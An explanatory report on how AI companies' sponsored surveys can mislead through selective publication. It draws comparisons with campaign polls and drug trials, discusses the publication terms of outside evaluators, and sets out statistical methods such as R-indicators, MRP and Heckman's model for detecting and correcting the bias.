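A sponsor can mislead people with accurate surveys if it releases only the results it likes. Suppose a company runs five polls on whether AI does more good than harm, and the true share who say yes is 50%. Each poll is a random sample of about 280 people, which gives it a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3 points. The polls are unbiased, but their results differ by chance. On average, the lowest of the five comes in at 46.5%, the next at 48.5%, and the others at 50%, 51.5% and 53.5%. These results average 50%, so publishing all five would give an accurate picture, but publishing only the highest would overstate the share by 3.5 points on average.

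More generally, if a sponsor runs several equally good polls and releases only the most favourable,

expected bias = E × standard error

where E is the average value of the largest of that many random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five polls E is 1.16, and 1.16 × 3 is 3.5.

| Polls run, best one released | Expected bias, 280 people per poll | Expected bias, 10,000 people per poll |
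|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 0.9 points |

A less selective sponsor still causes bias. If it releases every poll that comes out above the true figure and withholds the rest, the released polls will be too high by about 0.8 standard errors on average, or 2.4 points with the smaller samples.

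Chance changes the results of very large surveys so little that a sponsor gains little by running several and publishing the most favorable one. The Anthropic Public Record has a stated margin of error of 0.6 points. Anthropic would have to run about 1,800 such surveys to expect chance alone to make one of them a full point too high. A sponsor of large surveys can gain much more by choosing which questions to report.

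### Choosing questions, cut-offs and dates

Differences in results caused by question wording don't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to ask about the same subject, and their results have a standard deviation of 10 points. The most favourable result will be about 12 points above the average of the five, whether the survey has a thousand respondents or a million. The sponsor can get this result by asking only that question, or by asking all five and putting the most favourable result in the headline.

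Comparing groups gives a sponsor more results to choose from. If two groups don't differ on any of 20 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Public Record covered 17 hopes, 20 harms and 14 work tasks, and any of these results could be split by state, party or education. Anthropic calls what it published a snapshot, so readers know that it selected results but not what the others were.

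A sponsor can get several figures from even a single question. In the Public Record, respondents rated their worry about each harm on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. A stricter cut-off would have reduced the share worried about job losses, which was reported as 64%. Anthropic's choice made the public look more worried about its industry, contrary to what a reader suspicious of the company would expect.

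A sponsor can also choose when to publish. Suppose approval of AI falls from 50% to 44% over six months and then recovers over the next six. A sponsor that surveys people every month but publishes only when the figure is back at 50% will leave the impression that approval never changed. Delay also makes results out of date. In Gallup's polls on job losses, opinion moved six points in a year. At that rate, a figure published six months after the interviews is off by three points.

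YouGov finished interviewing for the Public Record on 11 December 2025, and Anthropic released the results on 12 June 2026. Readers can't infer Anthropic's motives from the delay alone. The survey was the first wave of a new series and had 52 separate samples to analyse. Anthropic also gave the dates and described the results as what Americans believed in late 2025. Delays also happen when the sponsor has no product to sell, as with AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers.

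### Polls that election campaigns release

Election campaigns keep most of the polls they commission private. The ones they release show how much selective publication can distort results, because the election later reveals the true figure. HuffPost's *Dueling Partisan Polls Confirm A Toss-Up In Illinois Senate Race* describes Charles Franklin's study of polls released during the 2000 to 2002 elections, which found that partisan polls overstated support for the sponsor's side by about 3 points and understated the opponent's by about the same, shifting the lead by about six. According to Reader (2010), the forecaster Nate Silver used to subtract six points from such polls as a rule of thumb. Silver more recently put the average bias at about 3 points for presidential campaigns and somewhat more for other races, in *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*.

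Releasing only the most favorable polls could produce errors of this size. With 600 voters, the standard error of the lead is about 4 points, so the best of five polls would overstate the lead by nearly 5 points on average. *In defense of internal polling* (Askarinam, 2024) quotes Natalie Jackson, who works for a Democratic polling firm, as saying that all internal polls are meant to be accurate, but that a campaign that releases one is probably "being strategic about that".

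Selective release can't be the only reason campaigns' internal polls lean towards their own candidate. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained internal polls from Mitt Romney's campaign that the campaign hadn't picked out for publicity. They leaned towards Romney by an average of almost 5 points, according to Silver. Public polls leaned the same way that year, though by less. Silver says this is because campaigns attract true believers and their pollsters dislike bringing the boss bad news. A constant lean also does little harm, because the campaign can still tell which states are closest. If AI companies' surveys have similar problems, publishing all of them wouldn't fix those problems.

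The number and timing of releases can also distort the overall picture. An analysis on the political science blog Mischiefs of Faction found that partisan organisations supplied a strong majority of the polls in the final weeks of close Senate races in 2022, with almost two pro-Republican polls for every pro-Democratic one. Democrats then did better than expected. In the 2018 races, nonpartisan pollsters had supplied most of the polls in the final weeks.

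Campaigns don't always release the results that make them look strongest. Askarinam notes that some publish very close results to frighten donors into giving.

Campaign polls are an imperfect comparison for AI surveys. A campaign repeatedly asks the same question of small samples, so it can choose from many results that are favorable by chance, whereas most AI surveys are larger and many happen only once. Campaign pollsters also have a reason to be accurate, because an election can expose a misleading poll, and AI surveys face no such test. In 2014 a poll released by Eric Cantor, then the Republican House majority leader, showed him 34 points ahead in a primary that he lost by 11, and Republican strategists turned against his polling firm.

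### Trials that drug companies pay for

In medicine, researchers can study results that sponsors never published, because American drug companies must tell the regulator about trials they run to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 trials with what appeared in medical journals.

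| Regulator's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the regulator | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), when the true share was 38 out of 74 (51%). The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the regulator's data did. Eleven of the misleading results came from published trials, so counting missing studies would have revealed only part of the problem. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

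*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Possible explanations include that companies publish selectively and that they compare their drugs with weak alternatives, much as a pollster might choose a convenient question.

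Applying the 27% to AI surveys would be a mistake. A failed trial can cost a company a drug's entire revenue, while an awkward opinion poll costs an AI company far less. A drug company clearly wants its trial to succeed, but it isn't always clear which result an AI developer wants from a poll. Most importantly, the drug regulator had a list of trials to compare with those published in journals. Nobody has such a list for AI surveys, so nobody can measure what share of them developers publish.

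### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research with negative findings, such as on jobs lost to AI. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company in September 2025. Sources told WIRED that in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* both summarise WIRED's report, so the three articles count as one source.

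OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that it is also "an actor in the world" and people expect it to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon's message is compatible with either publishing bad news alongside a plan to deal with it or holding bad news back until there is a plan.

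The dispute had some history. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in October 2024, he said that his team was disbanding and that its economic researchers would move under Chatterji (Fortune, 2024). Brundage complained that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI was so prominent and people reviewed its output "from so many different angles". Chatterji reports to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, according to Gizmodo. Researchers have reason to expect trouble over unwelcome findings when their work passes through the department that manages the company's public image, even if nobody blocks a paper.

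Neither article identifies a survey that OpenAI withheld. Their closest link to surveys is that Chatterji co-wrote OpenAI's study of scientists in its ChatGPT programme. If a later survey found widespread disappointment among those scientists, outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI published the results.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who can see a company's private evidence and publish without its permission could expose selective publication. METR didn't have full freedom to publish its review of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and in May METR (2026) published its conclusion that the risk report's evidence was inadequate.

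The unused veto is modest evidence of Anthropic's openness. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Even an unused veto can influence an evaluator's wording, though a review this critical gives little sign of that. The public risk report only summarised the staff survey, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

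For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their AI agents, and none of them had the right to approve the final report. But METR let each participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. Participants could also redact information about themselves, and METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment.

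In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has a rule that it controls the analysis and wording of its reports, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

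In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they allow OpenAI to request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

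Critics say these terms leave OpenAI too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has a stake in the matter. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint to NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

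### Do these terms cover surveys?

These agreements cover surveys only when they concern what an assessor is reviewing. Anthropic has used staff surveys to judge the risks of its models, so METR's right to publish about risks and practices should extend to them. That right probably doesn't extend to the Public Record or the surveys of Claude users, which mostly measure opinions and working habits. METR also can't access customer data, which would make it hard to check who answers the user surveys.

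ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors' tasks at OpenAI, which concern models, training and safeguards and don't include reviewing surveys. An assessor could still hear about one. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had polled its researchers about a new model and shelved an alarming result, Apollo couldn't report this without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof, and it couldn't look for the poll on Slack. Anthropic used Slack to poll 130 staff on productivity, so an assessor without access could miss a similar poll.

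### Good reasons to withhold results

Some results should stay private. Anthropic has based safety decisions on surveys of as few as seven employees, and a breakdown of their answers by team could reveal what one person thinks of the company's plans. Staff may also be less frank if they expect their answers to become public. Publishing a survey about an unreleased model could reveal the model's abilities to competitors or its weak points to attackers.

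Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, lists similar grounds for redacting its risk reports: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It also commits Anthropic to disclosing that each redaction exists. But this commitment covers only text removed from a risk report, so it doesn't require Anthropic to disclose a survey that was never in the report.

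Poor data is another good reason to withhold a survey. The Bible Society would have done better to withhold its YouGov figures on churchgoing than to publish and later retract them. But a sponsor may look harder for faults in results it dislikes. Suppose a company has ten pleasing surveys and ten disappointing ones, and half of each group have a serious fault. If it checks only the disappointing ones, it will withhold the five faulty ones and publish the other five along with all ten pleasing surveys. Two-thirds of its published surveys will then be pleasing, even though every survey it withheld had a serious fault.

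### What silence can reveal

Outsiders can learn something from a sponsor's silence only if they know that a survey took place and how often the sponsor publishes results of each kind. Turner and colleagues knew both for the antidepressant trials. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had a negative or questionable result, so anyone who guessed that an unpublished trial had such a result would have been right 96% of the time. If the companies had published both kinds of result at the same rate, the fact that a trial was unpublished would have been no evidence of its result.

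Even a correct guess that unpublished results are worse can lead to a wrong conclusion. In October 2020, CNN (2020) noted that Donald Trump was doing 5 points worse on average in released Republican polls than he had done in 2016, and reasoned that the unreleased polls were probably worse. It listed six states that Trump would lose if he did 5 points worse in the swing states, including Florida and North Carolina, both of which he won. The unreleased polls may well have been worse, but polls in general underestimated Trump that year, which outweighed the effect of selective release.

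Outsiders sometimes learn about a missing result from the sponsor itself. When Bernie Moreno's Senate campaign in Ohio released a poll in late 2023 that showed him ahead in the Republican primary, its memo also mentioned an earlier, weaker poll that the campaign had kept private. A gap in a regular series can also be a clue. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, for example, is missing the tally of staff answers on whether a new model could replace a researcher. Anthropic may have stopped asking the question, or it may have asked and not published the answers. Outsiders have good reason to ask Anthropic which it was, but they can't infer from the gap what the staff would have said.

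## How can selection bias be detected?

Anyone can check what a sponsor has disclosed about a survey, but testing for selection bias requires records of the people invited, an experiment built into the survey, or a large set of comparable surveys.

### What the published report discloses

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* lists 12 kinds of information that researchers should give when they release survey results. The table applies nine of them to the Public Record, as Anthropic reported it in June 2026, and to the survey of 16 staff in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

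| What AAPOR asks for | Public Record | Opus 4.6 staff survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and conductor | Anthropic paid, YouGov did the fieldwork | Anthropic did both |
| Exact wording and any context that might influence answers | Two questions quoted, the rest paraphrased | Key question paraphrased |
| Population | Online US residents aged 16 and over | Technical staff, total number not given |
| Frame and recruitment | YouGov's panel, with quotas; nothing on how members joined or what they earn | Research and infrastructure staff; nothing on how many Anthropic asked |
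| Dates | 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Not given |
| Sample size and precision | 51,993, with a margin of 0.6 points | 16, with no margin |
| Weighting | Five characteristics | Not mentioned |
| Quality checks | Not mentioned | Follow-up with five respondents |
| Limitations | Only that the results date from late 2025 | Discusses the choice of participants |

The Public Record's margin of error breaks AAPOR's rule for opt-in panels, which lets researchers state the precision of such a sample only if they describe the statistical model behind the figure and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise, they should say that the sample is not random and give no margin of error.

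The most important gap for the staff survey is the wording. The survey's title, opening line and the heading above the key question all count as context that might influence answers, and readers learned of them three months later, from METR's review. AAPOR wrote its list for public opinion research, not for a company's internal polls, but this survey supported a published safety decision.

AAPOR also expects researchers to disclose any use of AI. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), by an AAPOR task force, explains that this means reporting which tasks the AI did, how many human respondents there were, and how people checked the AI's work. Anthropic should disclose all of this for its interviews with Claude users, since Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers.

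A survey can have a high response rate even when most of the people originally approached never took part. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 86% of the panel members invited to its June 2026 survey on AI responded. But only 12% of the people Pew originally approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplying the four figures gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

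Poor disclosure is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence of bias, because a careless report can describe a good sample. Full disclosure doesn't rule out bias either. Pew discloses its response rate, for example, but at 3%, the people who responded could still differ substantially from those who didn't.

### Comparing respondents with the people who were invited

A sponsor with a list of everyone it invited can compare respondents and nonrespondents on whatever the list records. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, give an example from a 1998 Dutch survey, for which official registers covered the whole sample. In the sample, 12.1% of people received a social allowance, compared with 10.5% of those who responded in the first month. A second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47% to 60% but made the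 respondents slightly less representative, with the share receiving an allowance falling to 10.4%.

A difference in some characteristic between the people on the list who responded and those who didn't shows that the sample is unbalanced, and it biases results for opinions related to that characteristic. If there is no difference, the sample could still be unbalanced in ways the list doesn't record. For example, AI Impacts could compare researchers' jobs and citations but not their views on AI. A developer surveying its customers can also compare their usage.

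A *representativity indicator* combines many such comparisons into one number. The sponsor uses the list to estimate each person's response propensity and then calculates the standard deviation of these propensities, S. The indicator is

R = 1 − 2S

If everyone is equally likely to respond, R is 1. Schouten and colleagues also show how large the bias could be in the worst case:

largest possible bias = S × σ ÷ (average propensity)

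where σ is again the standard deviation of the answers. Take an evenly split question, for which σ is 0.5, and imagine that half of the people on a list respond at a rate of 20% and the other half at 10%. S is then 0.05, R is 0.9 and the largest possible bias is 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ 0.15, or 17 points. With rates of 65% and 55%, R is still 0.9, but the largest possible bias is only 4 points.

R is misleading without the response rate. When few people respond, response propensities can't vary much, which keeps R high. In METR's survey of technical workers, about 2% of the people emailed responded, and at that rate R can't fall below 0.72. Small samples also make R look better. In a sample of ten people, hardly any difference is statistically significant, so a researcher who counts only significant differences will get an R of 1.

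A more basic problem is that the sponsor can estimate propensities only from the information on the list. If people respond for other reasons, the true S is larger, and so is the possible bias. In *A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias*, Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing (2020) examined this in a Swiss social survey that 1,506 of 2,850 people had answered. They calculated an R of 0.79 from population registers, then compared the respondents with 583 nonrespondents who had answered a short follow-up survey.

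The original and follow-up respondents differed significantly on nine of 17 measures. The register-based propensities did not predict two of these differences. Of the original respondents, 54% had complete trust in the justice system, compared with 47% in the follow-up, and 52% often met people socially, compared with 43%. Weighting by the register data slightly widened the gap in trust. A check based on ages and addresses could just as easily miss a difference in trust in AI companies.

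### Early and late respondents

A sponsor that knows little about its nonrespondents often compares people who answered immediately with people who needed several reminders. The late respondents would not have answered if the survey had closed earlier, so they may resemble the people who never did. If people who needed more reminders are less enthusiastic about AI, the sponsor may conclude that nonrespondents are even less enthusiastic.

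In *Using Survey Participants to Estimate the Impact of Nonparticipation*, Lin and Schaeffer (1993) tested this reasoning on 1,386 Wisconsin divorce cases. Court records showed how much child support each parent owed or received, whether or not the parent took part in the survey. Mothers who needed more phone calls before an interview tended to receive more support, which suggested that nonparticipants received even more, but the nonparticipants' average was closer to that of mothers who had needed only a few calls. Lin and Schaeffer also tried using some groups of participants as stand-ins for similar nonparticipants. Neither method detected the full extent of the bias.

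Some people respond late because they are reluctant, and others because they are hard to reach. *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* adds that the date of an interview also depends on when the researchers first contacted each part of the sample. In an AI survey, late respondents may also have seen news that early ones hadn't, such as the launch of a new model.

A result that stops changing as more answers arrive is poor evidence that the survey has reached everyone. Lin and Schaeffer's running averages barely moved after five to seven calls, because each further call added few people. If 40% of 1,000 early respondents say yes and 20% of 50 late ones do, the total drops by one point, to 39%.

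### People who leave when the topic appears

Survey software can record the page on which each person drops out. A sponsor can use this to test whether the topic of AI affects who stays, provided the invitation doesn't mention AI and the survey begins with other questions, including one about interest in new technology. Suppose 1,000 people start, half of them keen on technology, and 20 of the keen half and 100 of the others leave when the questions about AI appear. The share of keen people then rises from 50% to 55% (480 of the remaining 880).

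People may quit a survey because of its topic, or because it is long or dull. To separate these causes, the sponsor can put the AI questions early for a random half of the sample and late for the other half. If more people quit at the AI questions in both halves, the topic is probably the reason.

The drop-out rate limits how much bias people can cause by quitting a survey partway. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 1% of the people who answered at least one question quit before the end, so their departure can't have changed any percentage by more than about a point. This limit doesn't cover bias from people who guessed the topic and never started.

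### Benchmark questions

A *benchmark question* asks about something for which a reliable source gives the true population figure, such as whether people voted. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a study in which researchers asked 29,937 American adults such questions in 2021. The adults were in six samples, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources. Pew Research Center compared the weighted results with government data for 28 variables on subjects such as health, work and family life. The average error was twice as large in the opt-in samples.

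To calculate the average error, a researcher first averages the absolute differences between the survey's shares and the true shares for each variable. If the true shares for a question with three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a survey finds 44%, 32% and 24%, the errors are 6, 2 and 4 points, and their average is 4. The researcher then averages these averages across all the variables.

A sponsor can't test for selection bias using a characteristic it has already weighted by, because weighting makes the sample match the benchmark on that characteristic. Pew weights by volunteering, for example, so the share of volunteers in its weighted sample is no evidence of the sample's quality.

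A survey's results can differ from a benchmark without selection bias. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites research by Kennedy and colleagues showing that opt-in surveys contain a significant amount of measurement error, so a representative sample may still have given inaccurate answers. A sample can also match the country on health and housing but have too many people who like AI.

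AI developers could check their survey samples against their own subscriber counts, a benchmark that other sponsors lack. Anthropic, for example, could ask Americans in its next public poll whether they pay for Claude. If 3% said they did and the true figure was 1%, either the sample would have too many of Anthropic's customers or some respondents would be answering falsely. Trap questions, such as Pew's about visiting the International Space Station, could help to tell which.

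### Building a test into the survey

Randomly varying whether an invitation names the sponsor shows whether the name matters, as it did in some of the experiments on charities and other sponsors. But a simple comparison of named and unnamed versions mixes selection with response effects. Three versions can separate them:

| When people learn the sponsor's name | Invented share who say AI does more good than harm |
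|---|---|
| In the invitation | 54% |
| On the first page, after they accept | 50% |
| After the last question | 47% |

The first two groups both know the sponsor when they answer, so the 4-point gap between them comes from differences in who accepted the invitation. The last two groups received identical invitations, so the 3-point gap between them comes from the sponsor's name changing people's answers, as long as few people quit after seeing it. The sponsor needs about 1,600 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

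This test can detect only bias that the name causes, and a difference between two groups doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

A more general test is to pursue nonrespondents. The sponsor picks some of them at random and tries much harder to reach them, often asking only a few key questions. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* explains that this is necessary because nobody can tell from respondents' answers alone whether the missing people would have answered differently. Random selection matters because the sponsor may otherwise pursue people it expects to be friendly.

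The way a sponsor follows up with nonrespondents can change the result. In 2005, Statistics Netherlands drew two random samples of 775 households that had not taken part in its labour survey. For one sample, it sent some of its best interviewers with the full questionnaire and let them offer incentives. Schouten and colleagues report that adding these answers made the survey more representative. For the other sample, it used a one- to three-minute questionnaire by phone, web or post. These new respondents were mostly similar to the people who had already responded, so adding them made the survey less representative.

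Some nonrespondents also skip the follow-up, as 761 of 1,344 did in the Swiss survey. Roberts and colleagues think that those who took part were somewhere between the original respondents and the most determined nonrespondents. A follow-up can therefore detect a bias but underestimate its size.

The sponsor can also have an independent organisation, such as a university, run the same questionnaire. If the university uses the same panel in the same weeks, a difference between the results suggests that the sponsor's name or its handling of the data matters. If the results match, both could still share the panel's bias. Using a probability panel instead would also test for that bias, although a difference would then be harder to explain. The university must be free to publish whatever it finds.

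### Comparing many surveys

With enough published polls, an outsider can estimate whether results differ by type of sponsor. Poll aggregators do something similar when they estimate how far each pollster leans towards one party. The usual method is a regression, which estimates the effect of the sponsor while holding other differences constant:

result = baseline + sponsor effect + wording effect + mode effect + date effect + error

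Mode is how people take a survey, such as online or by telephone. The four invented polls below each asked 1,000 people whether AI does more good than harm. All four ran online in the same month, so only the sponsor and the wording are left to consider.

| Poll | Sponsor | "Equally good and bad" offered? | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | No | 58% |
| B | Developer | Yes | 44% |
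| C | University | Yes | 40% |
| D | University | Yes | 38% |

The developer's polls average 51% and the university's 39%, a gap of 12 points. But one of the developer's polls, A, gave people no middle option. The other three polls used the same wording. Among them, the developer's result (poll B) is 44% and the university's average is 39%, so the estimated sponsor effect is 5 points. Comparing A with B gives an estimated wording effect of 14 points. A regression gives the same two estimates.

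Random sampling error alone gives the estimated sponsor effect a margin of error of about 4 points. The real uncertainty is much greater, because anything else unusual about poll B would look like an effect of its sponsor. Controlling for mode and date as well would require many more polls. Even then, no regression could separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the panel if every developer used an opt-in panel and every university used a probability panel.

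A sponsor effect could also come from something other than selection bias, such as response effects, small differences in wording that the analyst missed, or the sponsor's decision to publish only some of its polls.

One test for missing results relies on small polls varying more by chance than large ones. If the true figure is 50% and a sponsor releases only polls that come out higher, its released polls of 250 people will average about 52.5%, and those of 4,000 about 50.6%. Small polls that lean further in the sponsor's favour than large ones are therefore a warning sign. But small surveys may also differ because they cover unusual groups, such as a company's staff. The test also can't detect a sponsor that withholds all results on a question, or one whose surveys are all too large for chance to matter much.

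### Registering surveys in advance

Turner and colleagues used the drug regulator's list of trials to find those that companies had not published. AI developers could create a similar list by registering each survey with an outside body before it begins. The entry would contain the questionnaire, the target population, the planned sample size, any cut-offs for reporting the answers and a release date. If a company registered ten surveys and published only four by their release dates, anyone could see that six were missing and read their questions. Readers could also spot registered questions missing from a published report.

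Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 shows how useful a threshold set in advance can be. One trial tested whether the model could help experts plan difficult laboratory work, in which participants could make up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but later changed the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, and because the card gives both thresholds, readers can see that the change didn't affect the conclusion. Readers can't check the staff survey this way because Anthropic set no threshold for it beforehand.

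Registration doesn't show why a result is missing, and a sponsor may have a good reason for omitting it. Registration also wouldn't stop a company from running a private poll first and registering only the questions that got favorable answers. Polling firms could make this harder by registering every survey they conduct for an AI developer.

### When a check finds nothing

A check that finds no bias is evidence of its absence only if the check would probably have detected any bias present. Roberts and colleagues describe simulations in which representativity indicators could not distinguish random nonresponse from nonignorable nonresponse, especially when the indicator was high.

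Sponsors should report the largest bias that their data still allow, because "no significant difference" can describe results that allow very different amounts of bias. If naming the sponsor changes an answer by 1 point with a margin of error of 4 points, the true effect could be as large as 5 points. With a margin of error of 1 point, it is probably no more than 2.

A clean result should reassure a reader more when the check was more likely to catch a bias. Suppose a reader thinks a survey has a 50% chance of a serious bias, and a check gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the check would catch a serious bias 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to 42%. If it would catch one 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 10%.

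## How far can selection bias be corrected?

Ordinary weighting fully corrects a sample only if respondents hold the same views as nonrespondents within each group the pollster weights by. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post on polling methods, points out that most standard adjustments rest on this assumption. If it is false, the pollster needs another way to learn about nonrespondents or has to settle for a range of possible answers.

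### Weighting by AI use

Suppose 40% of a country's adults use AI. If 70% of users and 30% of non-users would say AI does more good than harm, the true figure for all adults is 46%. A poll of 1,000 people reaches 600 users and 400 non-users. *Poststratification*, the simplest kind of weighting, divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, so each user counts as 0.67 of a person (0.4 ÷ 0.6) and each non-user as 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4).

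| Who responds within each group | Users saying yes | Non-users saying yes | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of all opinions equally | 70% | 30% | 54% | 46% |
| People who would say yes, 1.5 times as often as the rest | 78% | 39% | 62% | 55% |

In the first row, weighting removes the whole error. In the second, it reduces the error from 16 points to 9. The pollster can't tell which row applies, because the weighted sample contains exactly 40% users in both.

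Pollsters often know the population totals for several characteristics but not how those characteristics combine. They might know that 40% of adults use AI and 35% are graduates, but not how many graduates use AI. *Raking* deals with this by matching one total at a time. Suppose a sample of 1,000 has 300 graduates who use AI, 200 graduates who don't, 200 other users and 300 other non-users. Scaling graduates down to 350 and the rest up to 650 leaves 470 AI users. Scaling users down to 400 and non-users up to 600 then leaves 337 graduates, slightly too few. The pollster repeats the two steps until both totals match the population. Raking makes the same assumption about nonrespondents as poststratification.

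### How an Xbox survey got an election right

The assumption becomes more plausible as the groups get narrower. Graduates who use AI daily and vote Democratic probably differ less from one another than graduates in general do. But narrow groups contain few respondents, and the average of two people's answers is a poor estimate of the whole group's view.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MRP) gets around this by borrowing information from similar groups. A statistical model predicts each group's answer from its characteristics. The estimate is then moved from that prediction toward the answers of the group's own respondents, and it moves further when there are more of them. As a rough illustration, let the prediction count as much as 20 respondents. If the model predicts 45% for a group and both of its two respondents say yes, the estimate is (2 × 100% + 20 × 45%) ÷ 22, or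 50%. If the group instead has 200 respondents and 60% say yes, the estimate is 59%. The pollster then averages the estimates for all groups, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues applied multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to the 2012 Xbox surveys. Over 45 days, 345,858 people, nearly all of them men, gave 750,148 interviews. Their unadjusted answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 groups, or about two respondents per group. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support was within 0.6 points of the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was within a point of the exit poll.

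Adjusting for political characteristics probably accounted for much of the correction's success. When Gelman and colleagues adjusted the same surveys for demographics alone, a false swing to Romney remained. A person's 2008 vote strongly predicted their 2012 vote, and exit polls of 101,638 voters showed how common each combination of characteristics had been in 2008. Respondents reported their past vote at the start, so they couldn't change that answer later to match a new preference.

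### What could replace past vote?

For opinions about AI, the obvious candidate is AI use, but nobody knows the true number of users. If a pollster weights by a wrong figure,

error in the result = error in the assumed share of users × gap between users' and non-users' answers

In the first row of the table, a pollster who thought that half the country used AI would get 50% instead of 46%, because the 10-point error in AI use is multiplied by the 0.4 gap between users and non-users. Published estimates of AI use differ by much more than 10 points. On questions where users and non-users agree, weighting by use doesn't change the result, even if the estimate of use is wrong.

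Another option is to weight by a general attitude to AI. A developer's pollster could ask Pew Research Center's question about whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, and weight the sample to match Pew's result. This would probably correct more of the bias than weighting by party or education, because the question is close to what AI surveys measure. But only about 3% of the people Pew originally approaches end up answering, and any bias in Pew's result would carry over to the developer's poll. Attitudes also change, so the two surveys would have to take place at about the same time.

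### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a different approach in the 1970s, which allows response to depend on opinion even among people with identical known characteristics. Leaving those characteristics out for simplicity, the model has two equations:

opinion = μ + e

a person responds if a + b × z + u > 0

Here μ is the population's average opinion, which the pollster wants to know, and e is how far a person is from it. The second equation describes willingness to respond. It includes z, something the pollster can vary, such as a payment, and u, everything else that makes a person willing. Both e and u follow a normal distribution, u with a standard deviation of 1. If they have a correlation c above zero, people with high values of opinion are likelier to respond, and

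respondents' average = μ + c × σ × λ
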